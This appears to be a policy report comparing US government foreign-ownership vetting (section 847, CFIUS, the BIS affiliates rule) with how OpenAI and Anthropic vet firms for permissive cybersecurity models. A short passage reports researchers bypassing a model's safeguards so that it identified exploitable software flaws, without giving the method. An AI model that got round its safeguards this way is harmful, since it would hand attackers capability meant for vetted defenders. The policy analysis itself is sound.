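Foreign-ownership vetting can work for these companies, but the US government has found it difficult. Most AI customers hold no government secrets, so the closest precedents are outside the clearance system. The Defense Department wants contractors that do unclassified work to disclose their owners. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) negotiates security agreements with ordinary businesses. The Commerce Department wrote an export rule that restricts a company once certain owners hold at least half of it, but suspended it within six weeks.

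### Section 847 and the Defense Department's proposed rule

If Marlow Gate tested only unclassified military networks, it wouldn't need a facility clearance, and DCSA would not normally examine its owners. Its testers could still learn how to break into a military hospital's computers.

Congress tried to close this gap with section 847 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, which requires many defence contractors to disclose their beneficial owners and any foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), whether or not their work is classified. The Department of Defense originally planned to finish the contracting rule in 2021, according to King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts*. In July 2024 the rule still did not exist, and GAO (2024) warned that officials were awarding contracts without full knowledge of the risks.

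The department published a proposal on May 7, 2026, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It would apply to contracts worth more than $5 million. Suppose Marlow Gate, which now has a Danish shareholder, wants a $6 million contract to test unclassified networks:

1. Before bidding, Marlow Gate submits the SF 328 and contact details for its foreign beneficial owners through DCSA's online system. By bidding, it vouches that the information is current, accurate and complete.
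2. DCSA reviews the information. The office that needs the work then decides, using DCSA's advice, whether the ownership creates a risk and whether Marlow Gate could mitigate it.
3. If there is a risk that Marlow Gate can mitigate, it must agree to the necessary measures when it receives the contract. It has 90 calendar days to put them in place.
4. The contracting officer cannot award the contract until DCSA's system lists Marlow Gate as eligible. The officer must check again before changing or extending the contract.
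5. If a later change might put Marlow Gate under FOCI, it has three business days to report the new owner's name and other relevant information. If DCSA notifies it of a risk, it has ten business days to start a plan.

The same requirements apply to subcontractors. Before Marlow Gate could award a subcontract worth more than $5 million, it would have to make sure the subcontractor was eligible, and the subcontractor would have to stay eligible throughout the work.

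The 90-day period departs significantly from the clearance system, in which a company under FOCI cannot get a facility clearance until protective measures are in place. Under the proposal, a company could start work and receive sensitive data up to three months before those measures were complete. This would avoid delaying contracts, but an owner who wanted the data might be able to copy it in a day.

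The proposal also had to replace the legal test for FOCI, because the existing test refers to classified information. For a company without a clearance, the new test is whether a foreign interest's power could endanger national security, compromise "sensitive data, systems, or processes", or harm the company's work on the contract. The proposal does not define "sensitive", and officials have no way to look up whether a process is sensitive as they can look up whether a document is Secret.

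### What the proposal would miss

The $5 million threshold limits how many companies are covered, but a contract's price is a poor guide to its danger. A firm supplying $20 million of gravel would have to disclose its owners unless the purchase counted as commercial, while Marlow Gate could test a military hospital's network for $600,000 without having to disclose its own.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in June 2026 to lower the threshold to $500,000, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put that figure in its draft of the next defence authorisation act. The full Senate had not yet acted on the draft when the law firm Covington published *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) in July. The lower figure would cover Marlow Gate's hospital contract, as well as a great many harmless ones.

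The proposal also exempts commercial products and services, such as software that a supplier sells to businesses generally. A senior official could remove the exemption for a contract that posed a security risk, but the department had not named the official. The exemption looks weak given the department's own argument that the risk comes from who owns a company and "not necessarily what is being procured". By that reasoning, a hostile owner would be just as dangerous when the company sells an ordinary product.

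### How many companies would it affect?

The department estimated that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, three times the number of cleared facilities. It began with the 3,774 organisations that won awards above $5 million in an average year between fiscal 2022 and 2024, leaving out exclusively commercial purchases. It then assumed two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each winner, and multiplied the numbers:

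3,774 × 2 × 5 = 37,740

The calculation does not quite match the assumptions. Two bidders per award would make 7,548 bidders, who must be counted because they also have to disclose their owners. If only the winners had subcontractors, there would be 18,870 subcontractors and 26,418 companies in total. If every bidder had five subcontractors, the total would be 45,288. Both totals count a subcontractor twice if it works for two bidders, and include subcontractors whose share of the work is too small for the rule to apply. The estimate is useful only as a rough indication of scale.

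The department also estimated that 57 percent of the companies, or 21,511, would be small businesses. It took that percentage from the 3,774 award winners and applied it to the other companies. Subcontractors are often smaller than the firms that hire them, so the true percentage could be higher.

DCSA would have to process the disclosures. Its annual FOCI caseload would rise from roughly 2,000 to 41,000, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and the new cases would cover up to $200 billion in purchases. DCSA has said it is ready and has a plan to avoid delaying awards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed DFARS Rule Could Require Disclosures and Mitigation Related to Foreign Ownership*, but its backlog of security reviews is a reason to doubt this. Reading a form from a company with two American owners should take much less time than inspecting a factory, but a twentyfold increase would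 strain most agencies even if the average case were simple.

### Industry's objections

The proposal drew 36 public comments. One of the most detailed came from CODSIA (2026), an umbrella group for eight trade associations whose members include defence manufacturers, software companies and builders. CODSIA supported the aim of finding dangerous owners but predicted delays and confusion. It is not a neutral source, because its members would bear much of the cost, but GAO's finding that DCSA's online system is slow and often out of service gives its predictions some support.

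CODSIA was particularly worried about contracts already under way. If the government wanted to extend Marlow Gate's contract for a year and DCSA had not finished processing an update, the contract could lapse even though nobody had found a problem. CODSIA wanted extensions to go ahead if the company had submitted its information on time and DCSA had not identified a danger that no measure could reduce.

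The associations also considered the deadlines unrealistic. A company may need the consent of its lenders, parent and foreign investors before it can change an investor's rights, and it might not get them all to agree to a plan within ten business days. It also could not always investigate a change of ownership, confirm the facts and identify the affected contracts within three business days. CODSIA asked for a schedule that depends on the risk and on how complicated the changes are. That would be fairer to honest companies, but it would give a hostile owner more time, so DCSA would need interim protections.

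Responsibility for subcontractors is harder to settle. A main contractor cannot see a subcontractor's ownership file in DCSA's system and cannot restructure the subcontractor's ownership. CODSIA therefore proposed letting contractors rely in good faith on what subcontractors told them, unless the contractors knew it was wrong. A contractor should at least be able to check whether DCSA lists a subcontractor as eligible. If it could rely on the subcontractor's word for that too, a subcontractor could pass the check by lying.

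CODSIA also raised a privacy problem that would affect any organisation collecting ownership records. Companies would have to enter foreign investors' contact details into a US government system, and some of those investors live in places with strict data protection laws, including the European Union. CODSIA's members reported that some agencies already ask contractors directly for the SF 328, which may contain commercial secrets. CODSIA wanted companies to send the form only to DCSA, which would tell everyone else whether the company was eligible.

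Support for stronger controls also came from outside industry. FDD, a Washington think tank, argued in *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2026) that the government's financial controls should keep up with its planned increase in defence spending.

Comments closed on July 6, 2026. The rule was still a proposal later that month, according to Covington, and no final version appears to have followed. After more than six years, section 847 provides a detailed design for vetting companies that hold no classified information, but no evidence of how well it works.

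### Agreements with ordinary businesses

CFIUS has more experience with such companies. If it finds that a foreign purchase or smaller investment would put national security at risk, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement that lets the deal go ahead on conditions. The company might have to store data in the United States, appoint government-approved security officers, or pay for an outside auditor.

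Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the law on foreign investment review, lets CFIUS accept such an agreement only if it decides that the agreement resolves the security concern. In making that decision, CFIUS must consider whether the terms are likely to be effective and whether officials can verify and enforce them. An agreement with strong terms can therefore fail if nobody could tell whether the company was obeying it.

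CFIUS can also punish a company that breaks an agreement. T-Mobile, a US phone company with a German parent, accepted one in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. The Treasury Department disclosed in 2024 that T-Mobile had paid a $60 million penalty for failing, in 2020 and 2021, to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and to report all the incidents promptly. The case shows that an agreement can bind a mainly commercial business, but CFIUS depended on the company to report breaches.

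### TikTok's proposed agreement

The best-known attempt to write such an agreement failed. In 2017 ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, bought Musical.ly, a Shanghai-based video app with a US office and many American users, and later merged it into TikTok. US officials feared that the Chinese government could force ByteDance to hand over Americans' data or secretly change which videos they saw. CFIUS reviewed the purchase, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its US operations. The Biden administration tried to negotiate an agreement instead.

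In August 2022 ByteDance submitted a draft agreement with several layers of protection:

- A separate US subsidiary would control American users' data, under directors approved by the US government.
- The US software company Oracle would store the data and inspect TikTok's source code, the instructions that programmers write.
- Outside auditors and monitors would check compliance.
- The US government could order the platform to shut down in the United States if the company broke certain terms.

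The directors would have had much the same job as outside directors under a special security agreement (SSA). The other measures addressed a problem a new board could not solve, because ByteDance's engineers in China would still have worked on the software. ByteDance told the courts it had spent more than $2 billion voluntarily carrying out parts of the plan.

Government officials rejected the draft. They objected that some American data would still go to China and that ByteDance's leaders would keep influence over the US business, according to the federal appeals court in Washington in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024). They also believed the government lacked the resources and visibility to detect violations. A Justice Department official told the court that TikTok had about two billion lines of source code, and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. Programmers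 would keep changing the code during the review.

The officials' deepest objection was that they did not trust ByteDance to comply. Monitoring can make up for some lack of trust if an inspector can see most of what matters. At TikTok, inspectors would have had to rely on the company to explain a system they could not fully examine.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance gave up control. ByteDance and TikTok argued in court that the draft agreement would have protected the country with less harm to free speech. The appeals court upheld the law in December 2024, deferring to the government's judgment that the agreement was inadequate rather than substituting its own view of the security risks.

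In January 2025, the Supreme Court also upheld the law, without dissent. It relied on the government's interest in stopping China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, and held that the government had some latitude in choosing a remedy. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow. Neither court tested whether Oracle's monitoring would have worked, so the rulings establish that the government could lawfully refuse the agreement but leave open whether other such agreements could work.

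One part of the law's definition of control covers an app if owners from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea hold at least 20 percent of the company behind it, even if they have no special rights. When TikTok announced a new US joint venture in January 2026, ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below that threshold.

### The 50 percent affiliates rule

Export controls have a much higher threshold. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists foreign organisations that cannot receive certain US technology without a licence. The restrictions traditionally applied only to the organisations named, so a listed Chinese manufacturer could order through a subsidiary with a different name unless the seller knew that the goods were for the parent.

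BIS published the affiliates rule on September 30, 2025, to close this loophole. It would extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations own a stake of 50 percent or more. BIS modelled it on a Treasury Department rule for economic sanctions, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

The rule adds together the stakes of different listed owners. Kharon, a firm that sells corporate risk data, gives an example in its *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ*. Listed company A owns 35 percent of company C and listed company B owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the restrictions cover C. If C owns 50 percent of company D, the restrictions cover D as well. The rule counts C's full stake in D because C is itself restricted, even though A and B together hold only a 25 percent indirect interest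 in D.

The rule depends on how much of a firm a listed company owns, not on whether it controls the firm. Suppose a listed company owns 49 percent of a security firm in Singapore and chooses its chief executive, while the employees own the rest. The Singapore firm would escape the automatic restriction. If the listed company owned 50 percent but had no control over the firm, the restriction would apply. An owner near the threshold could therefore avoid the restriction by selling a few shares, and still keep its power over the firm.

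BIS tried to limit this weakness by treating a large minority stake as a warning sign that requires further investigation. If an exporter knows that a listed organisation owns part of a foreign customer, the rule also requires the exporter to find out how much. If it cannot, it must get a licence before going ahead. This would give a customer with secretive owners a reason to identify them. Under the SF 328, by contrast, a company that makes reasonable efforts in good faith can leave some owners unidentified.

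The rule concerns exports, so it does not cover US companies. If a listed company bought all of Marlow Gate, the rule would not stop an American supplier from selling to Marlow Gate in Baltimore, although CFIUS could review the acquisition.

### A rule suspended for trade talks

The affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The suspension covered every country, so it also benefited listed companies in Russia.

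In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. China simultaneously gave certain US companies another two months' relief from its own trade restrictions, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again. The older restrictions on the listed organisations still apply, and an exporter can still break the law by selling to a subsidiary that is acting as a front for one of them.

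None of this was a judgment on whether the rule worked, and the owners were no less dangerous in December 2025 than they had been in October. But a company that had built its customer checks around the rule would still have had to decide whether to keep them when the legal requirement disappeared.

Even when in force, the rule might not cover a foreign firm that uses an AI model over the internet. BIS has long held that letting someone abroad use software on a US server is not an export, as long as the person cannot download it and receives no controlled technology. The law firm Wiley described that position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

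A new BIS rule, issued in November 2026, narrows the exception for computing power. It requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide very large amounts of computing to certain customers. Those customers are organisations that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This test is easier to apply than adding up shares, but a Singapore-based company with several large Chinese investors could pass it as long as none of them was its ultimate parent. The threshold is also far more computing than a small security firm would need to look for software flaws.

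### Comparing the approaches

| | Disclose and mitigate | Negotiate an agreement | Restrict by percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | Section 847 proposal | CFIUS agreements | Affiliates rule |
| What triggers it | A defence contract above $5 million | A foreign purchase or investment that creates a security risk | Listed organisations own at least half of a foreign company |
| Who examines the owners | DCSA | CFIUS | The exporter |
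| Does it cover a minority owner with control? | Yes | Yes | No, but the stake is a warning sign |
| Usual result | The company limits its owner's influence within 90 days | The company accepts conditions designed for it | The exporter needs a licence |
| Status in early December 2026 | Apparently still a proposal | In use | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

A percentage test requires the least government work because sellers do most of it. BIS expected the one-year suspension to save only about 245 licence applications, according to Thomson Reuters' *BIS suspends 50% affiliate ownership rule*, while the section 847 proposal would give DCSA about 39,000 more cases a year. The 245 figure excludes the hours exporters would spend tracing owners and the sales they would abandon to avoid doing so. A percentage test also needs a list of dangerous owners, so it cannot identify a hostile investor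 who isn't on the list.

Case-by-case disclosure can reveal dangers that an ownership percentage doesn't show, such as the listed company that chooses the Singapore firm's chief executive. It also gives a harmless investor that owns 60 percent a chance to explain itself. However, two officials could reach different decisions about similar companies. A company seeking a clearance can dispute a FOCI finding, but the section 847 proposal includes no appeals process, and CODSIA asked the department to add one. A private seller would need its own way of handling complaints.

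A negotiated agreement can fit a business too complicated to describe well with a form or an ownership percentage. But it needs supervision for as long as the foreign owner remains, and TikTok's experience suggests that it works badly when officials distrust the owner and the product is hard to inspect, which is often when they most want an agreement. For a small customer, negotiating one could alone cost more than the access is worth.

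The approaches are easier to defend when combined. A seller could refuse companies controlled by known hostile owners, accept those with simple and verifiable ownership, and investigate the rest. The affiliates rule already works partly this way, with a fixed line at 50 percent and further investigation of large minority stakes. Investigators would still need reliable information about who the owners are, and a private fund that conceals an investor could defeat all three methods.

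## How do AI companies now vet firms that want privileged security access?

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly check that a firm exists, does real security work and protects its accounts. Anthropic also refuses firms controlled by owners in places where it does not sell its products, such as China. In its published guidance, neither company asks applicants to list their owners, so a firm with a hidden hostile owner might pass.

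### OpenAI's programme since February 2026

OpenAI's programme began as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. Security teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only part of it. In April 2026, OpenAI added higher tiers and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security requests, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The company did not think it should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It wanted "clear, objective criteria" for access, such as strong identity checks, and planned to automate the decisions over time.

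The models soon became more permissive. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how models at two levels of access responded to a request to test an exploit on a live server. GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered a defensive check instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and used it to break into a test service.

The account rules also became stricter. Users of the most permissive models had to use a login method that a fake website cannot capture, although organisations could instead attest that their own sign-on systems met this standard. Individual members have needed a hardware-backed passkey since September 1, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

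By June, OpenAI was calling its wider security effort Daybreak and describing Trusted Access as the "governance model" for it. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Red is for advanced testing, and only organisations can apply. The application form, which used to have Trusted Access in its name, is now headed "Request Daybreak Access".

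A firm with Red approval still needs separate permission for the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI limited the model's November 5 release to a small number of approved customers because misuse could greatly strengthen cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

### Applying to OpenAI

Suppose Marlow Gate applies for Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the main steps:

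1. Marlow Gate submits a form that identifies the company and a contact person, and explains how it would use the access.
2. Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the contact to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of the identity check a bank runs on a new customer.
3. OpenAI makes its own checks and decides whether the firm is eligible for Blue, Red or both.
4. If OpenAI approves the firm, a Marlow Gate administrator turns on the access for particular people or projects.

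OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. The last factor is hard to reconcile with the promise of objective criteria. A company that protects millions of computers can contribute more than Marlow Gate, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy. Buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee approval.

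OpenAI's published terms and guidance do not mention owners. Banks often use Know Your Business checks to identify beneficial owners, but OpenAI describes its verification step only as a check of the applicant's ID and basic information about the business. OpenAI can also ask for further "trust information", which might reveal a hostile owner, but nothing in the public documents shows that it would.

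Marlow Gate's more immediate problem is that it makes its living by testing other organisations' networks, and ordinary Daybreak access excludes security services that a firm sells to outsiders. A bank's written permission would not lift this exclusion. OpenAI directs firms that do such work to a separate partner programme.

### What OpenAI's terms require

The programme terms that OpenAI published in August 2026 add to its ordinary services contract. Marlow Gate must warrant that its answers on the form are "true and correct in all respects". The person who signs promises only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after diligent inquiry. A mistake could therefore put Marlow Gate in breach even though the chief executive signed in good faith.

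Marlow Gate must also tell OpenAI in writing about any material change to its answers. For example, if it had applied to analyse malware and later wanted to write exploits, it would have to report the new use. Failing to report a material change is a material breach of both the programme terms and the main contract.

This duty depends on the questions on the form. If OpenAI asked Marlow Gate who owned it, the firm would have to report a sale to a Dutch group. If OpenAI asked only for the firm's name, address and planned work, the group could buy every share and the firm's answers would still be true. A cleared company, by contrast, must report such a sale while it is still under discussion.

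Only Marlow Gate's own staff with a valid need may use the access. The company may not share its login details with third parties, and it needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell the model's capabilities. It must report suspected unauthorised use immediately. It is also responsible for everything anyone does with its credentials, even if they are stolen.

The indemnity gives the firm a financial reason to be careful. Suppose one of Marlow Gate's testers used the model to break into a hospital that had not agreed to a test, and the hospital sued OpenAI. Marlow Gate would have to cover OpenAI's damages and legal costs, and the liability limits in its main contract would not protect it. That could ruin an established firm, but a front company with no money would have much less to fear.

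OpenAI can suspend or end the access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. It can also ask for more documents or impose new conditions first. Because OpenAI doesn't have to prove that Marlow Gate misused the model before cutting it off, it can act quickly, but an honest firm could lose the tool in the middle of an investigation.

A separate tier, Government Trusted Access for Cyber, is for defensive work that supports an approved government mission, government systems or protected infrastructure. Contractors can join, but only for that work. Marlow Gate might get this access for its military project, but could not use the access on its own network or sell a product based on it. The tier also prohibits offensive operations.

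### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic had a general rule about customers' ownership before it had a vetting programme for security work. In September 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred organisations whose owners control them from regions where Anthropic does not offer its products, regardless of where the organisations operate. The ban covers any organisation that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

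Anthropic's reasons were that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that its employees may find it hard to refuse, whatever their views and wherever they are. Anthropic also said such a company could use Claude, its AI model, to build applications that end up serving a hostile military, or train a competing model on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Like the FOCI test, these reasons concern what an owner or its government could force a company to do.

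If a Shanghai company bought 60 percent of Marlow Gate, Anthropic's rule would bar Marlow Gate from using Claude, even in Baltimore. The Commerce Department's suspended affiliates rule does not cover US companies. A purchase by the Dutch group would not break Anthropic's rule, because Anthropic sells its services in the European Economic Area.

The rule's wording leaves some cases unclear. Two Chinese companies that together owned exactly half of a firm would fall short of the 50 percent test, but they might still control the firm, and the broader part of the rule prohibits such control. The test refers to companies, so it does not clearly cover an individual owner in Shanghai. The announcement also doesn't say whether to measure indirect ownership by multiplying the stakes along a chain of owners or by tracing control through the chain.

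Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the policy on supported regions part of each business customer's contract. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. They must promptly report a compromised account, but the general terms don't require them to report a change of owner. The terms forbid a customer to transfer its contract without Anthropic's consent, but a sale of shares probably wouldn't count as a transfer, because the customer would still be the same company. Marlow Gate would break the regions policy if it kept using Claude after the Shanghai purchase, but Anthropic might have to discover the purchase itself.

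### How Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing

Anthropic first shared its Mythos model in April 2026 with a limited group of companies and institutions because it considered the model too good at finding software flaws for wider release. Firms could join the group, called Project Glasswing, only by invitation. By early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

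Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the members as organisations that secure the most critical software. This was a practical way to choose members, because Anthropic did not need a registration number to confirm that Microsoft was a real company, and a repair to Microsoft's software could protect many people. But it favoured large, well-known organisations, so Marlow Gate, which makes no widely used software, would have had little reason to expect an invitation.

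The members found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software added 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the flaws are rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only a limited number of members. With findings on this scale, much depended on choosing the members well.

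### Applying to Anthropic

Smaller firms had another route from April. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* was a short form for customers whose legitimate security work Claude had blocked. It led to the original Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on less powerful models than Mythos. On October 6, Anthropic combined this programme with Glasswing and created three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
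|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

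Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires every organisation to give its legal name, address and business registration number, and to describe its security work. The person applying needs government-issued photo ID.

Red Team Access, the natural choice for Marlow Gate, requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international forum for security response teams, or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. If Marlow Gate had none of these, it would need all of the following:

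- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. These checks would stop many fake firms but would do little to expose a hostile owner behind a real one.

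Marlow Gate would also have to attest that it checks its employees' backgrounds, controls the devices they use and restricts outgoing network connections. Anthropic's software can enforce some other rules directly. If an organisation that uses Claude through Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. The organisation can add only people on the team named in its application. The software cannot establish whether Marlow Gate's background checks were adequate.

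Approval normally covers only work on a firm's own code, products and infrastructure. To test a bank's network, Marlow Gate would need a second approval for a "managed service". Its staff would have to operate the model and give the bank only a finished report they had reviewed. The bank could not send requests to the model or see its raw answers. Marlow Gate would also have to name a company officer responsible for the service and apply separately for each additional service.

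In October 2026 the programme's guide also listed reasons Anthropic might deny a firm access: the firm's legal environment, and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access. These reasons could apply to a firm whose ownership is below the 50 percent line. The list was no longer in the guide in early December, so applicants now have less information about how Anthropic judges these risks.

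The October guide also said that Anthropic was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities. The customers who sponsored a defence contractor for its facility clearance could therefore count against the contractor. Marlow Gate would probably avoid this problem, since most of its clients are banks and hospitals.

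### Access through cloud companies

Many firms use AI models hosted by a cloud company, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, instead of dealing directly with the provider. When OpenAI expanded its programme in April, it warned that it might know less about who was using its models on outside platforms, and why. It said it might limit the most permissive models there.

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which customers to approve, even when those customers come through a cloud company. Customers who use Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock service still need OpenAI's approval. Anthropic requires firms to link their cloud accounts to its portal and prove that they administer those accounts. It also restricts its programme on Bedrock, because the service does not yet let people review requests that automatic monitors have flagged.

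Data retention presents a similar difficulty. Some customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their requests, often to protect confidential information, but this makes misuse harder to investigate. Anthropic requires members of its programme to accept data retention unless their organisation already has an exemption. OpenAI generally requires projects that keep no data to have a separate safety-processing arrangement before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

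### The US government's part

The government became involved in choosing customers on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

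The order treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to the department's long-standing position on software that runs on a US server. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

On June 26 the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. About 100 organisations could then use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). That was roughly half the number in Glasswing earlier that month. From then until June 30, when it lifted the remaining controls, the government was in effect deciding which companies could use a commercial product.

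OpenAI also restricted the first release of its GPT-5.6 models in June, at the government's request. It described the first users as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Wingrove and Metz went further, reporting that the government had approved them. A government that is only told the names has no veto over them. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said it did not want government access reviews to become the long-term default.

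Anthropic now reviews each new application for Specialized Access, its highest tier, "in collaboration with the US government", but its guide does not name the agency or the final decision-maker. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new approval for current models. In October, Anthropic said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, including some outside the United States.

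### Ways around the checks

Anthropic introduced its ownership rule because companies based in regions where it had already prohibited use were still getting access, sometimes through subsidiaries in other countries. A Chinese company could, for example, set up a business in Singapore that truthfully gave a Singapore address. Anthropic did not say how many companies had done this. The new rule prohibits access through such subsidiaries, but Anthropic still has to find out who owns them.

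A prohibited company could also try to use an approved customer's account or buy access from a reseller. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid unauthorised resale, but use of a borrowed login can look much like ordinary use. To make borrowing harder, OpenAI normally accepts automated requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses. This would not stop an approved customer's employee from sending requests from the office on someone else's behalf.

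Attackers may not need to pose as customers if they can get round the safeguards on a public model. The government's concern about Fable 5 arose from a report in which Amazon researchers said they had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it identify software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic disputed the report's significance and denied that the method gave ordinary users the more sensitive capabilities of Mythos, but it trained a new filter that it said blocked the method more than 99 percent of the time. If such a bypass worked reliably, vetting firms for access to the restricted model would achieve much less.

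### Comparing the two providers

The table covers organisations that apply for the providers' security programmes.

| Provider and subject | What the provider checks | Who checks it | What happens when facts change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: identity | The business and the person applying | Persona, then OpenAI | The firm must report material changes to its answers in writing |
| OpenAI: security work | The firm's abilities and planned use | OpenAI | The firm must report a materially different use, and OpenAI can set new conditions |
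| OpenAI: ownership | Published guidance does not mention it | Unclear | The firm must report a new owner if this changes an answer on the form |
| Anthropic: identity | Legal name, address, registration number and the applicant's ID | Anthropic | A different organisation needs its own application |
| Anthropic: security work | A description of the work, plus proof of experience for Red Team Access | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access | The firm needs a new approval for each service it offers clients |
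| Anthropic: ownership | Whether owners in an unsupported region control the firm | Anthropic, which can ask the firm for information | The firm may lose the right to use Claude, but the general terms do not specifically require it to report a new owner |
| Anthropic: account security | Login methods, devices and background checks | The firm attests to them, and Anthropic's software enforces some rules | Access can stop automatically until the firm meets the rules again |

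## Which parts of the clearance model would fit AI customers, and which would not?

An AI provider could copy the clearance system's ownership questions, named officers and change reports almost as they are. Sponsorship, network separation and yearly reviews would have to work differently, and outside directors would rarely be worth the trouble. The main obstacle is that a private company has few ways to catch a customer that lies about its owners.

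### What a provider can take back

The government vets strictly before granting a clearance partly because it cannot make anyone forget a secret. An AI provider can end a customer's access, so it can approve a firm on less evidence and widen that access gradually. Anthropic already does something like this by letting a firm that applies for one of the higher tiers use a lower one it already qualifies for while the review continues.

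The provider cannot take back exploits the customer already has. Many of them lose their value once software makers issue patches and users install them, whereas a warhead design can stay dangerous for decades. But patching can be slow. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's policy memo, *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, points out that hospitals and utilities need their systems running all day, so an old exploit might work against them for a long time.

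A provider can keep records of what its customers ask the model, but these records don't show who else gets the results. Suppose Marlow Gate's testers look for flaws in a bank's software with the bank's permission, and Marlow Gate's owner secretly copies what they find. The requests would look exactly like those of an honest firm. Monitoring might catch a customer that attacks the wrong target, but the provider would need to know about the owner to suspect this misuse.

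### Who has the power to check

DCSA can draw on government background investigations and counterintelligence reports, and anyone who knowingly lies on the SF 328 risks prison. A provider has the customer's documents, public registers, any commercial databases it pays for, and a contract, but it cannot order an investment fund to name its investors.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that AI developers design their access programmes without a full view of the threats, while the US government has classified intelligence. The government could help without running the programmes itself if providers sent an agency the names of a firm and its owners and the agency said whether it objected. Anthropic's joint reviews for Specialized Access may already work roughly like this. An honest firm would find it very hard to answer a refusal based on secret evidence, so it would need some way to appeal.

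For now, such an arrangement would probably have to be voluntary, because the government's power to decide who may use a commercial model is unsettled. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it cited a law on emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. A bill pending at the time, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given the department explicit power over remote access, which Mayer Brown took as a sign that existing law does not provide that power.

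### Ownership records in the United States

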